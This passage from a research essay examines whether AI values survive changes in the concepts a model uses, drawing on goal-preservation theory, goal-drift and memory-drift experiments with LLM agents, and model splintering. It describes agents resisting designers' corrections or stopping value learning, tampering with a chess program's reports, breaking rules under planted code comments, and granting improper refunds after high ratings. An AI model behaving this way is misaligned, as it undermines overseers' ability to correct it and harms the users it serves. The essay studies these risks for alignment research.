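If many of a model's values depend on its concept of the assistant's character, an ontological shift that altered this concept could change all those values at once. A refinement might split "helpful assistant" into two concepts, an assistant that does what users ask and one that does what is good for them. Training could then attach the model's behaviour to either. But none of these experiments tested such a shift. In each, researchers changed a model's training data, and the data themselves favoured certain answers or a certain character.

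The methods were also poorly suited to detecting new concepts. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on text from before fine-tuning and expected the model's representations to stay much the same. Vetter and colleagues note that their comparison shows only which existing features grow stronger or weaker, and suggest using crosscoders to look for new ones. Within these limits, the results suggest that values can change a great deal while concepts stay the same.

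To isolate the effect of an ontological shift, researchers would have to change a model's concept without rewarding any particular choice. For instance, they could teach one model that a familiar kind of thing comes in two varieties, without favoring either, and train a second model for just as long without dividing the concept. They would then check that the first model's features had split and compare how the two models' choices changed.

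Even factual training data can pass on the values of the model that wrote it. Liu and colleagues had models with strong group preferences answer 5,000 questions on common sense, general knowledge or mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion, yet in every comparison the smaller models shifted towards the preferences of the models that wrote the answers. Both sets of lessons would therefore have to come from the same source. Otherwise, the experiment might measure the effect of the sources' different values instead of the effect of the new concept.

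## Would a system that learns and reflects keep its values?

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the data that changed a model's values, and the model could not influence that choice. An agent that could edit its own code or influence its own training might resist such changes. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. For example, a chess program whose goal is to win can expect to win more games if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the goal from changing. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a theorem and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in one particular way.

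### Three chess players

In their model, the agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the utility function it will have from the next step on. A utility function *u* assigns a number from 0 to 1 to any history of actions and observations. The agent maximises the total over all future steps, with later steps counting for less. In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

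A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It types the command because doing so guarantees it the highest possible score forever. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes its present strategy will keep choosing its moves. It is therefore indifferent to typing the command and might do so by accident. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but expects its future self to choose its later moves. It foresees that typing the command would make it stop caring about winning, so it doesn't type it.

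In symbols, the three agents maximise

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{k+1}\Big] \\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{t}\Big] \\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{changed}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u_{t}\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

where *t* is the present step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The label "same" marks a prediction in which the present strategy makes every later choice, and "changed" marks one in which each modification affects the choices after it.

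Suppose, for example, that in a single game the agent has a 60% chance of winning if it keeps trying and a 1% chance if it stops caring, and that typing the command does not use up a move.

| Agent | Value of ignoring the command | Value of typing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal strategy, every strategy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so adopting a successor that would choose badly after some observation would lower its expected utility, and an optimal agent would not do it. It may still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that makes the same choices. Hibbard's earlier proof was based on the assumption that an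 agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so, but the new theorem holds without that assumption.

Goal preservation is a problem if the designers chose the wrong utility function, because a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem also covers only the utility function, not the observations that go into it, so the agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

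### A goal the agent can no longer apply

The theorem assumes that the agent can always use its present utility function to evaluate a possible future. Everitt and colleagues guarantee this by defining utility over actions and observations, which keep the same form whatever the agent believes. They also give the agent a single fixed rule for predicting observations, and that rule already covers everything it will ever learn. De Blanc had rejected goals defined over observations because people care about the world itself.

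The guarantee disappears if the goal refers to something in the agent's model of the world. Suppose a realistic agent values diamond, and someone offers to make it value graphite instead. It refuses because the change would lead to a worse future by its present goal. Later it discovers isotopes, and its goal does not specify whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count. Even if the agent is determined to keep its goal, it may have no way to tell which definition of diamond would preserve it.

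The reasoning of Everitt and colleagues suggests that a cautious agent could make its diamonds only from carbon-12, which counts under either definition, although they do not discuss this case. This approach works as long as some option is good under every candidate definition and does not take too many resources. It would not help an agent like Wentworth's person who wants ghosts to be happy, because no action can make a ghost happy if ghosts do not exist.

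Refusing to learn is a poor alternative, since an agent built to make diamonds will probably make fewer of them if it avoids learning physics. Everitt and colleagues mention a related problem with agents that are supposed to refine their utility function as they learn. A realistic agent has an incentive to modify itself to stop learning what to value, because it evaluates every later refinement by its current utility function.

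### How reflection could reshape a value

People sometimes revise their values even when no new facts force them to. Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes one way this happens. An agent starts with many narrow values and comes to see them as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His clearest example is utilitarianism, whose followers start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. He compares the process to how physicists treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

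Ngo expects an agent to trade off simplicity against conservatism, his term for its attachment to its existing values and goals. The result can be good or bad. An AI that values obedience and human morality might come to value whatever its users would want under ideal conditions. One that values emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over them. The original values would then matter only as means to the broader one, and the AI's behaviour might not change until it met a situation in which serving the broader value required it to act differently.

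Ngo argues that a value is simple if the agent can express it easily with the concepts it already uses to predict the world. An ontological shift that adds a new concept can therefore make a new value attractive, even if nothing was wrong with the old ones. An AI with no concept of influence, for example, couldn't group its social habits under that concept. Ngo compares the process to grokking, but he gives no example of a trained network whose values have changed in this way.

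One commenter objected that better understanding need not change a value. Suppose someone wants a certain gear to turn once a minute, and then learns what the whole machine does. The gear still turns as before, so the person has no reason to want anything different. Ngo answered that such isolated values are rare. If the gear wears down and someone replaces its parts, it matters whether the person cared about that piece of metal or about whichever gear drives the piston. They eventually agreed that an agent has no reason to change a value that conflicts with no other and refers to something the agent already models correctly. They disagreed about how often both conditions hold.

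A related argument concerns agents built on language models, which developers train to break a task into subgoals and check that each one serves the larger purpose. An agent that does this well may ask what purpose the user's instruction serves, and then why it follows instructions at all. It has to guess the answer, because its most basic goals are tendencies in its weights that nobody wrote down. If it concludes that it never had to follow instructions, and can save that conclusion to memory, one line of reasoning could affect everything it does afterwards.

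Reasoning about a goal can leave the goal unchanged. People can question why they want water and still be thirsty. But reasoning can also change what people do while the desire remains. Hunger strikers still feel hunger, but they refuse food for the sake of something they decided mattered more. An AI might likewise keep its trained tendencies but act on its explicit conclusions. No published experiment seems to have let a model reason at length about its own goals and then measured whether it pursued different ones.

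### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment non-profit, predicted that an AI's abilities would at some point suddenly generalise far beyond its training tasks, but that its alignment would not generalise with them. He called this the sharp left turn. He reasons that experience corrects false beliefs and bad plans in every domain, so learning in one domain helps in others, but nothing corrects a wrong goal in the same way. His main precedent is human evolution, which selected people for having descendants. Their brains turned out to be capable of physics and spaceflight, but they also invented contraception to avoid having children.

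Thane Ruthenis replied in *Goal Alignment Is Robust to the Sharp Left Turn* (2022). He accepted that many safety methods would fail at the sharp left turn, including any that rely on human feedback, but argued that a goal the AI really had would survive. People never adopted the goal of genetic fitness, but they kept the values they did have as civilisation developed, and they now try to preserve those values into the future. In his view, an AI would do the same, and would also work out how its goal applies to new situations and ontologies, a process he calls goal translation.

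The example of human evolution supports both Soares and Ruthenis, because Soares asks whether the designer's goal survives and Ruthenis asks whether the agent's own goal does. They differ in what they assume about concepts, though neither puts it in those terms. Ruthenis's reply helps the designers only if the AI already has a concept of what they want before its abilities grow rapidly, has a goal attached to that concept, and can find the corresponding concept afterwards. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not give them a goal attached to it.

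Modern AI systems have one advantage over early humans, because a language model learns about human values from text before anyone trains it to act on them. But the RoBERTa experiments showed that a network can represent a concept long before it tends to use it. Goal translation also requires that a correct translation exist, and in cases like carbon-14 there may not be one.

### Quantum mechanics and lost faith

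Human experience seems to support both answers. People who learn quantum mechanics discover that solid objects are very different from what they had imagined, but they still enjoy the same food and friends. People who lose a religious faith may change how they spend their time, whom they marry and what they think is wrong. Both groups have replaced part of their ontology, though learning quantum mechanics arguably involves the more radical replacement.

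Two differences probably separate these cases, though this is an inference from familiar examples, not an established result. The first is whether the new ontology keeps the thing the person valued. Under quantum mechanics, soup and friends still behave as they always did at the scale people care about, but someone who concludes that there is no God has lost the object of their prayers. As Ngo remarks, it would be odd to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods.

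The second difference is how many other values depend on the one that lost its object. A child who stops believing in Father Christmas loses him as completely as the adult loses God, but little else changes as long as the presents still arrive. The adult may have fasted, forgiven enemies and stayed in an unhappy marriage because God required it, and each of these commitments will now lapse unless the adult has another reason to keep it. Many former believers remain as kind as before, presumably because their kindness never depended on faith alone.

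If this is right, the size of an ontological shift is a poor guide to its effect on values. A complete revision of fundamental physics might not change an AI's values, while a small change to one central concept could affect nearly all of them. For a language model, the assistant's character might be such a concept, so a change in how the model understands that character could change many of its values.

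The analogy with people may overstate or understate how stable a system's values would be. A person's taste for sugar hardly depends on beliefs about sugar, because the body supplies the pleasure every time, whereas a trained network in ordinary use receives no such signal. But Ngo warns against generalising from moral philosophy, because people feel the strongest urge to systematise morality and rarely feel it about food. He expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, because brains are smaller and learn from less data, and so have a greater need for simplicity.

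### Drift over long tasks

Experiments on goal drift test the more modest question of whether an agent sticks to the goal in its instructions as a task goes on. In the original design (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025, *Technical Report*), a language model manages a simulated investment fund with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. It then receives news reports and emails that favour the other goal but never contain an order to switch. The drift score is the fall, under this pressure, in the share of its budget that it invests according to its goal, so a fall from 80% without pressure to 60% with it gives a score of 0.2.

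Four models from 2024 with a plain instruction to maximise profit scored from 0.51 to 0.93 after 30 rounds of trading. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. They had more trouble returning to their original goal after temporarily pursuing another. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens.

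Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own responses with random text, drift increased with the number of such examples. They concluded that the models were continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

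Newer models can resist pressure to abandon a goal, but some still continue an earlier pattern of behavior. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift over 30 rounds in seven models released in 2025. When each model took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In another test, the researchers reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while Claude with reasoning switched on adopted the new one. Most models recovered well in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the setting.

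All these goals came from prompts. Arike and colleagues did not test values acquired in training, although they cite evidence that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values unprompted. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) came closer by setting instructions against values that training had probably instilled. Agents completed 12 programming tasks in a row under a rule, such as one favouring speed over security, while the code contained comments in favour of the opposite. GPT-5 mini was breaking the speed rule in every run by the ninth task, but it rarely broke a rule that favoured security, regardless of the comments.

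In that experiment, the learned value overrode the instruction. However, some of the comments claimed to come from auditors or lawyers, and a careful human programmer might have reconsidered too. Learned values also did not always prevail. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes disobeyed its instructions by following comments that urged it to export personal records without anonymising them.

Ordinary conversation seems to cause less drift than this kind of pressure. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) assigned values to simulated people and compared the positions they took in their first two conversations with those they took over their whole history. By the stricter measure, 1.9% of the people simulated by GPT-4o drifted, as did 6.4% of those simulated by the small model Gemma-4-E4B. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that frontier models' style of response drifted after long programming sessions,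 but it did not measure their goals.

### Drift through memory

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't carry its conclusions from one task to the next. An agent with long-term memory can, because it saves notes about its work and reads them back later. The notes it reads can influence the ones it writes next, so a small change in how it interprets its task could build up without any further training.

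In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies that worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With access to its notes, it refused 54.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised refusals to only 66.9%.

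The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 customer-service conversations and tested the agent after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until the sixtieth conversation, when it began giving refunds it should have refused. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable request and received a high rating.

The agent's values probably did not change here. It may have wanted high ratings all along and discovered an easy way to get them, in which case the memory exposed an existing proxy goal. Irrelevant memories can also distort behaviour. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes about a user's character, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money. The models then chose worse settings for software tools in tasks where those traits should not have mattered, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05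 to 0.12 when the notes were neutral.

Drift of this kind is easier to reverse than a change to the weights. In a further test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models hand-written records of past successes and failures in sales, service, medicine and finance. The models often chose whatever had received good feedback before, even when this went against the interests of the person they were serving. Without the records, none did. Deleting the memory would therefore restore the original behaviour, but the agent would also lose everything useful it had learned on the job.

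## How can values be carried through a change of concepts?

It would be better to let an agent keep its new concepts and extend its values to them than to delete its memory. Decision theorists have studied how an agent should revise its beliefs and preferences when it discovers a possibility it had never considered, which is part of this problem.

### Making room for a new possibility

In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out possibilities, and the remaining ones share the lost probability in proportion. An appraiser who learns that a stone isn't glass raises the probabilities of diamond and quartz by the same factor. The method has no step for adding a mineral she had never heard of. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed running it backwards. A new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so their ratios stay the same. If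 the new possibilities have a total probability of δ, the probability of each old possibility *s* becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = (1-\delta)\,p(s)$$

Suppose the appraiser gives diamond a probability of 0.5, glass 0.3 and quartz 0.2, and then hears of moissanite, which looks much like diamond. If she gives moissanite 0.1, the others fall to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. Diamond and glass are still in the ratio 5 to 3.

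The rule doesn't determine δ. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine an agent's first probabilities either. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, leave less undetermined by assuming that the results of different acts are independent. An agent that knows how likely an act's newly discovered results are can then work out all its other new probabilities. They think the assumption is reasonable for the risks of fracking and of importing liquefied gas, but not for two ways of catching the same virus.

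Karni and Vierø's treatment of values is less helpful. They assume rather than prove that old values survive, by requiring the agent to rank gambles over the old outcomes exactly as it did before. Its new utility function therefore matches the old one wherever the old one applied, but they leave the value of a new outcome open. Their model also cannot split an outcome. Discovering a new act can divide a state of the world into finer states, but discoveries only add outcomes and never divide existing ones, so "diamond" could never become two outcomes with different values. Karni and Vierø (2016) later let an agent assign a utility to consequences it cannot yet imagine. Such an agent could be wary of discoveries in general, but it still could not tell in advance which isotope to favour.

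Even for beliefs, the agent must first decide which new possibility corresponds to which old one. Suppose another appraiser thinks a stone is equally likely to be diamond or glass, then learns that laboratories can grow diamonds and assigns a probability of 0.2 to the stone being lab-grown diamond.

| What "diamond" meant before | Mined diamond | Laboratory diamond | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any diamond | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
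| A diamond from a mine | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both rows follow the rule. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) uses counterexamples by Mahtani to argue that theorists must explain how an agent revises its list of possibilities before they can say how it should extend its probabilities. De Blanc's map φ was an attempt at the first step.

Other philosophers doubt the ratio rule. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether an agent that encounters a new concept should hold its other beliefs fixed as far as possible. In a summary of their argument, Stefánsson calls the rule "not generally fitting" and defends a more restricted one. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with slightly less than full confidence in its original probabilities may drop them altogether when it becomes aware of something new. He thinks this may suit transformative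 experiences better.

### When refining a value pays

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) covers the case that Karni and Vierø leave out, in which an agent discovers that one of its options was really several. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. They think they can only divide it or fight over it, until they work out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

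Their main theorem concerns a single agent. Let *A* be the option the agent currently rates highest, with utility *U*₀(*A*). Refinement splits *A* into two versions with utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂, and *q* is the probability of the first version given *A*. The agent does not know these three numbers beforehand, but it has expectations about them. Then

$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2] < \mathbb{E}[\max(u_1, u_2)]$$

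The main condition is the equality, which means that the agent must not expect reflection to make *A* look better or worse on average. For the inequality, there must also be some chance that the two versions differ in value, and each version must have a nonzero probability. Refinement itself must not use up anything the agent values. The inequality then follows because the larger of two different numbers always exceeds a weighted average of them.

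Suppose an agent's best plan is to make diamonds, which it values at 10, and it would unknowingly make equal amounts from each of the two isotopes. It expects that on reflection one kind will turn out to be worth 14 and the other 6, but it can't yet tell which. The average is still 10, but after reflecting, the agent can choose to make only the better kind and get 14.

If each refinement also brings a loss, London and Mohseni advise the agent to keep refining as long as the expected gain is at least as large as the loss, provided the gains shrink towards zero. With gains of 4, 1.5 and 0.5 and a loss of 1 each time, it should refine twice, for a net gain of 3.5. They also show that refinement has some chance of resolving a conflict between two values. Someone torn between honesty and kindness may find a way of telling the truth that is both more honest and kinder than every alternative, so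 they don't need to weigh one value against the other.

The gain comes entirely from being able to choose between the versions. An agent that can't separate isotopes still gets 10, however carefully it reflects. The theorem also measures the gain in refined utilities, so it assumes that the refined values are the right standard. London and Mohseni say they are modelling an agent that states its existing commitments more precisely, not one that changes its preferences. After an ontological shift, it may be unclear which has happened. An agent whose reflection turned "keep the diamond safe" into "keep it looking safe" could satisfy every condition of the theorem.

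This also explains an apparent conflict with Everitt and colleagues, whose realistic agent has a reason to stop learning what to value. London and Mohseni's agent accepts correction because it treats its present utilities as estimates of the utilities it would assign after reflection, not as the standard for judging refinements. A designer who wants an agent to carry its values through a shift would have to build in this attitude, and the theorem does not show how to do that.

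### Detecting that a concept has splintered

An agent also has to notice when one of its concepts needs refining. AIXI would not notice, because it switches from a program that models classical physics to one that models quantum physics by the same procedure it uses for every other update. Stuart Armstrong calls the event it would miss "model splintering", in which moving to a better model undermines a goal or safety measure or makes it unclear.

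He describes a model by its features, the situations it covers and the probabilities it gives them. When a better model replaces it, some of the new situations correspond to old ones. Let *m* be the map that takes each such situation *e* back to its old counterpart. A new reward function *R*\* is an acceptable extension of the old one, *R*, if

$$R^*(e) = R(m(e))$$

for all of them. The equation resembles de Blanc's translation, but it leaves *R*\* free in situations that have no old counterpart. A goal splinters when several simple extensions satisfy the equation and disagree about the new situations.

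Consider a robot that earns a reward for each red object it puts in a bin, in a factory where every red object is a smooth cube and every blue one is a furry egg. Once it can perceive shape and texture, "red", "smooth" and "cube" all fit its past rewards, but "red" and "cube" disagree about whether a blue cube belongs in the bin. Extra detail does not always cause such disagreement. If the robot merely learns to tell red from reddish purple, and every cube is one or the other, all the natural extensions of its goal still agree. Only simple extensions count, because "every red object except that one" also fits the past rewards, and if such rules counted, every goal would always have extensions that disagree. But the simplest extension can be wrong. If the manager keeps one cube in a display case for visitors, the simplest rule would have the robot put that cube in the bin too.

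Some of the most important features may never vary in training. An AI that learned to tell happy people from sad ones might later replace people with cheerful robots. Everyone in both groups was human, so the AI could not learn from the data that being human mattered.

Armstrong's proposed response is concept extrapolation, in which the system forms several extensions of a concept that agree on the old cases, looks for new cases on which they disagree, and then either acts cautiously or asks someone. Researchers have tried the first steps with classifiers. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023) describes a method in which a network learns several rules at once. Each rule must fit the labelled examples, but training encourages the rules to give different answers on unlabelled examples from the new setting. A person then labels a few examples from that setting, and the system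 keeps the rule that fits those labels best. The researchers report better performance on image and text benchmarks in which the data change between training and use.

Suppose the labelled pictures show only black cats and white dogs. One rule might sort by colour and the other by species, which would give different labels to white cats and black dogs. If labels are always right, one label on such a picture is enough to choose between the rules. If one label in ten is wrong, following the majority of three such labels selects the wrong rule 2.8% of the time. Labels on black cats don't help, so if only 5% of the new pictures separate the rules, someone labelling pictures at random would need about 20 on average to reach the first useful one.

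The pressure to disagree can also produce differences that don't matter. If half of the new pictures are ordinary black cats, a system that tries to disagree about all of them must invent a bad rule. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. The newest method, from *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), makes the disagreement selective. It is meant for cases where every labelled example contains the misleading feature, so the labels cannot favour the right rule.

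These methods are better at choosing between extensions than at handling the shift itself. A classifier can separate colour from species only if it can detect both. An agent with no concept of an isotope would produce several rules about diamonds, and none of them would mention neutrons. Concept extrapolation therefore has to start again whenever the system acquires new features.

### Acting before the question is settled

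Suppose a system has found two extensions of "diamond". The first, which has a probability of 0.8, includes stones made of carbon-14, and the second does not. Plan A makes many carbon-14 stones, while Plan B makes fewer stones, all of carbon-12.

| | Carbon-14 counts (0.8) | Carbon-14 does not count (0.2) | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Plan B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
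| Ask, then choose | 100 | 70 | 94 | 70 |

Plan A has the higher expected value, but plan B has the better worst case. B is also the better choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 30, compared with 70 for A. If a reliable person can answer, asking first raises the expected value from 80 to 94, so the system should ask unless the time or effort involved outweighs that gain of 14.

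The choice is less robust than it looks in the table. Suppose the system suspects there is a third extension it has not thought of, under which B would still yield 70 and A nothing. If it gives this extension a probability of 0.15, the ratio rule lowers the probability of the first extension to 0.68 and A's expected value to 68, which puts B ahead. B is ahead whenever the third extension's probability is above 0.125, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine whether it is.

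The calculation also assumes that a point under one extension is worth a point under the other. A utility function has no natural unit, so multiplying every number in the second column by ten would not change which plan is better if that extension is correct. But B would then have an expected value of 196, while A would still have 80. Taking the worst case does not avoid the problem in general, because it also compares numbers across extensions. Plan B is safe here mainly because its stones count as diamonds under both extensions.

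Asking is worth less if the person may be wrong. If the answer is correct with probability *r*, whichever extension is right, the value of asking is

$$38r - 24$$

as long as this is positive. An answer that is right 90% of the time is worth 10.2. Below about 63% it is worth nothing, because the system should choose plan A whatever the person says.

Asking someone directly fails if they have never heard of isotopes, because they can only guess. The system could explain isotopes first, but it would have to explain them honestly, which brings back the difficulty of training a direct translator. It would also be choosing which facts to stress. The system could instead ask about consequences the person already understands. For example, carbon-14 is radioactive and slowly turns into nitrogen, and a jeweller can say whether she would mind a stone that did that. This works only if the system knows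 which consequences matter to her.

Even after a good explanation, she may have no settled view. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have not stated in enough detail from preferences that are undefined. Asking more questions helps with the first kind. With the second, her answer creates a preference rather than reporting one, and a different explanation might have produced a different answer. A cautious system could then prefer plans like B as long as they remain good enough, and treat her answer as a decision she can revise.

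### Correcting the system after every shift

Developers may never need a general method if they can retrain a system each time its concepts change. This is close to current practice, and some evidence is encouraging, since a little retraining removed most of the misalignment in Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o model. If each correction had an independent 98% chance of preserving the intended goal and no later correction could repair a failure, the goal would have about a 67% chance of surviving 20 corrections. The chance would be much higher if developers could recognise and repair failures.

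The danger is that a failure may go unrecognised. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents whose mistaken beliefs about cause and effect guide their actions, which determine what they observe. A colonial governor who pays for dead cobras learns of his mistake when people start to breed them, but a tribe that prays every morning to make the sun rise never learns that it would rise anyway, because the tribe never skips a day. Halpern and colleagues show that an agent may fail to reach correct beliefs or stable behaviour even after infinitely many observations. Their agents have a fixed measure of utility, so the model does not cover changes in values. But a developer who retrains and tests a system only on familiar cases may, like the tribe, never see evidence of a mistake.

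A series of small corrections can also hide an ambiguity. Suppose the sorting robot moves to a second factory, where colour and shape vary independently, but the robot can still see only colour. It keeps collecting red objects because it can form no other rule. Later it learns to see shape. If it checks its goal against its behaviour in the second factory, "red" fits and "cube" does not, so the goal looks clear. But people approved only its behaviour in the first factory, which fits both. Armstrong therefore recommends looking for splintering relative to the original training situation rather than the latest extension. To do this, developers would have to keep the original examples and compare every new set of concepts with them.

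A probe for a concept such as harm could serve as a quicker check. Developers would fit it to one checkpoint and see whether it still worked on the next. Its performance depends on how far the concept's direction has turned. Suppose that the average activity for harmful and harmless inputs differs by *d* standard deviations, and that the noise is equal in all directions. After a turn through an angle θ, the old probe scores

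$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before. The next table uses *d* = 3.

| Turn in the concept's direction | Old probe's AUROC | Newly fitted probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 45° | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The old probe's score falls even though the network represents the concept equally well in every row. Steering vectors, which developers add to a network's activity to strengthen a concept, have the same weakness. After a 60° turn, an old vector pushes along the concept with half its former strength and pushes more strongly in another direction. Stecher and colleagues found that early feature directions were useless in the finished model they tested, so turns large enough to matter do occur.

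Fitting a new probe at every checkpoint accounts for changes in a concept's direction, but it requires labels that distinguish the concept from its rivals, as Jayabahu's experiments with ally and rival games showed. For a larger successor, developers must first learn a conversion between the two networks, because the successor's activity usually has more dimensions. They would fit that conversion to inputs both networks handle, which may not involve the distinctions that only the larger one draws.

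A probe that still detects a concept doesn't show that the network's values are unchanged. Suppose a network splits its concept of carbon into two isotopes and starts to favour one of them. An old probe for carbon could still detect both perfectly, so developers would need to check the network's choices as well as its concepts.

### How to test the main claim directly

None of this shows whether changing a trained network's concepts changes its values. To find out, researchers need to teach a network a finer distinction without giving it new information about its goal. A simple game would be enough for this experiment.

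The agent first learns to collect gems and leave pebbles. Every stone carries two marks, each a dot or a stripe, and at this stage the two marks always match. The agent therefore becomes equally familiar with dots and stripes in both positions, but has no reason to learn whether marks match. The researchers check that it hasn't learned this distinction by using a probe and by offering it gems with unmatched marks, which it should collect as readily as matched ones. If it doesn't, they need a less obvious distinction.

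In the second stage the agent watches stones move and learns to predict which way each will drift, which depends on whether the stone's marks match. It earns no reward and makes no choices. The layers that learn this must also feed into the agent's choices, or the new concept could not influence them. The researchers then repeat the probe, which should now detect matching marks, and let the agent choose among the two kinds of gem and a pebble.

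| What the agent does after the second stage | What happened to its goal |
|---|---|
| Collects both kinds of gem equally and leaves pebbles | It extended to the new kind |
| Collects matched gems and treats unmatched ones like pebbles | It narrowed to the kind it was trained on |
| Collects unmatched gems in preference to matched ones | It shifted to the new kind |
| Shows no preference between gems and pebbles | It was lost |

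The first two results both fit the training data, so the researchers should say in advance which one would count as keeping the goal.

Any further training can disturb a network's behaviour, so the experiment needs a comparison group. Agents in this group would watch the same number of stones for the same length of time, but the direction in which the stones drift would depend on their size, which the agents can already perceive. The difference between the groups would measure the effect of the new concept. For half the agents in each group, the stones should drift the opposite way, in case agents prefer things that move left.

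The researchers should also control for the agents' expectations. If agents come to believe that unmatched gems are harder to reach, they may avoid them even if their values haven't changed. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) raises a similar difficulty about people, whose beliefs after a discovery reflect ordinary learning as well as the new possibility. The researchers should therefore remove the drift, give the agents a chance to learn that it is gone from stones that are neither gems nor pebbles, and only then test their choices. Finally, they should suppress the new feature inside the network. If the agent's choices return to what they were, the new concept probably caused the change.

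The number of agents matters more than the number of choices each one makes, since agents can differ widely by chance. Suppose the share of collected gems that are matched varies between agents with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 agents in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference.

No published study seems to have done this. Brown and Young also trained agents in two stages, but their second stage taught a new goal. Warstadt and colleagues varied how much their language models knew, but they did so before teaching the task rather than after. Langosco and colleagues made an agent choose between a red line and a yellow gem, but did not change its concepts between training and the choice. Any of these set-ups could be adapted, and Warstadt and colleagues' would be the easiest to extend to language models. Researchers could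 teach a model to favour an invented substance, then have it read neutral texts explaining that the substance comes in two forms, while a comparison group of models reads other texts from the same source.
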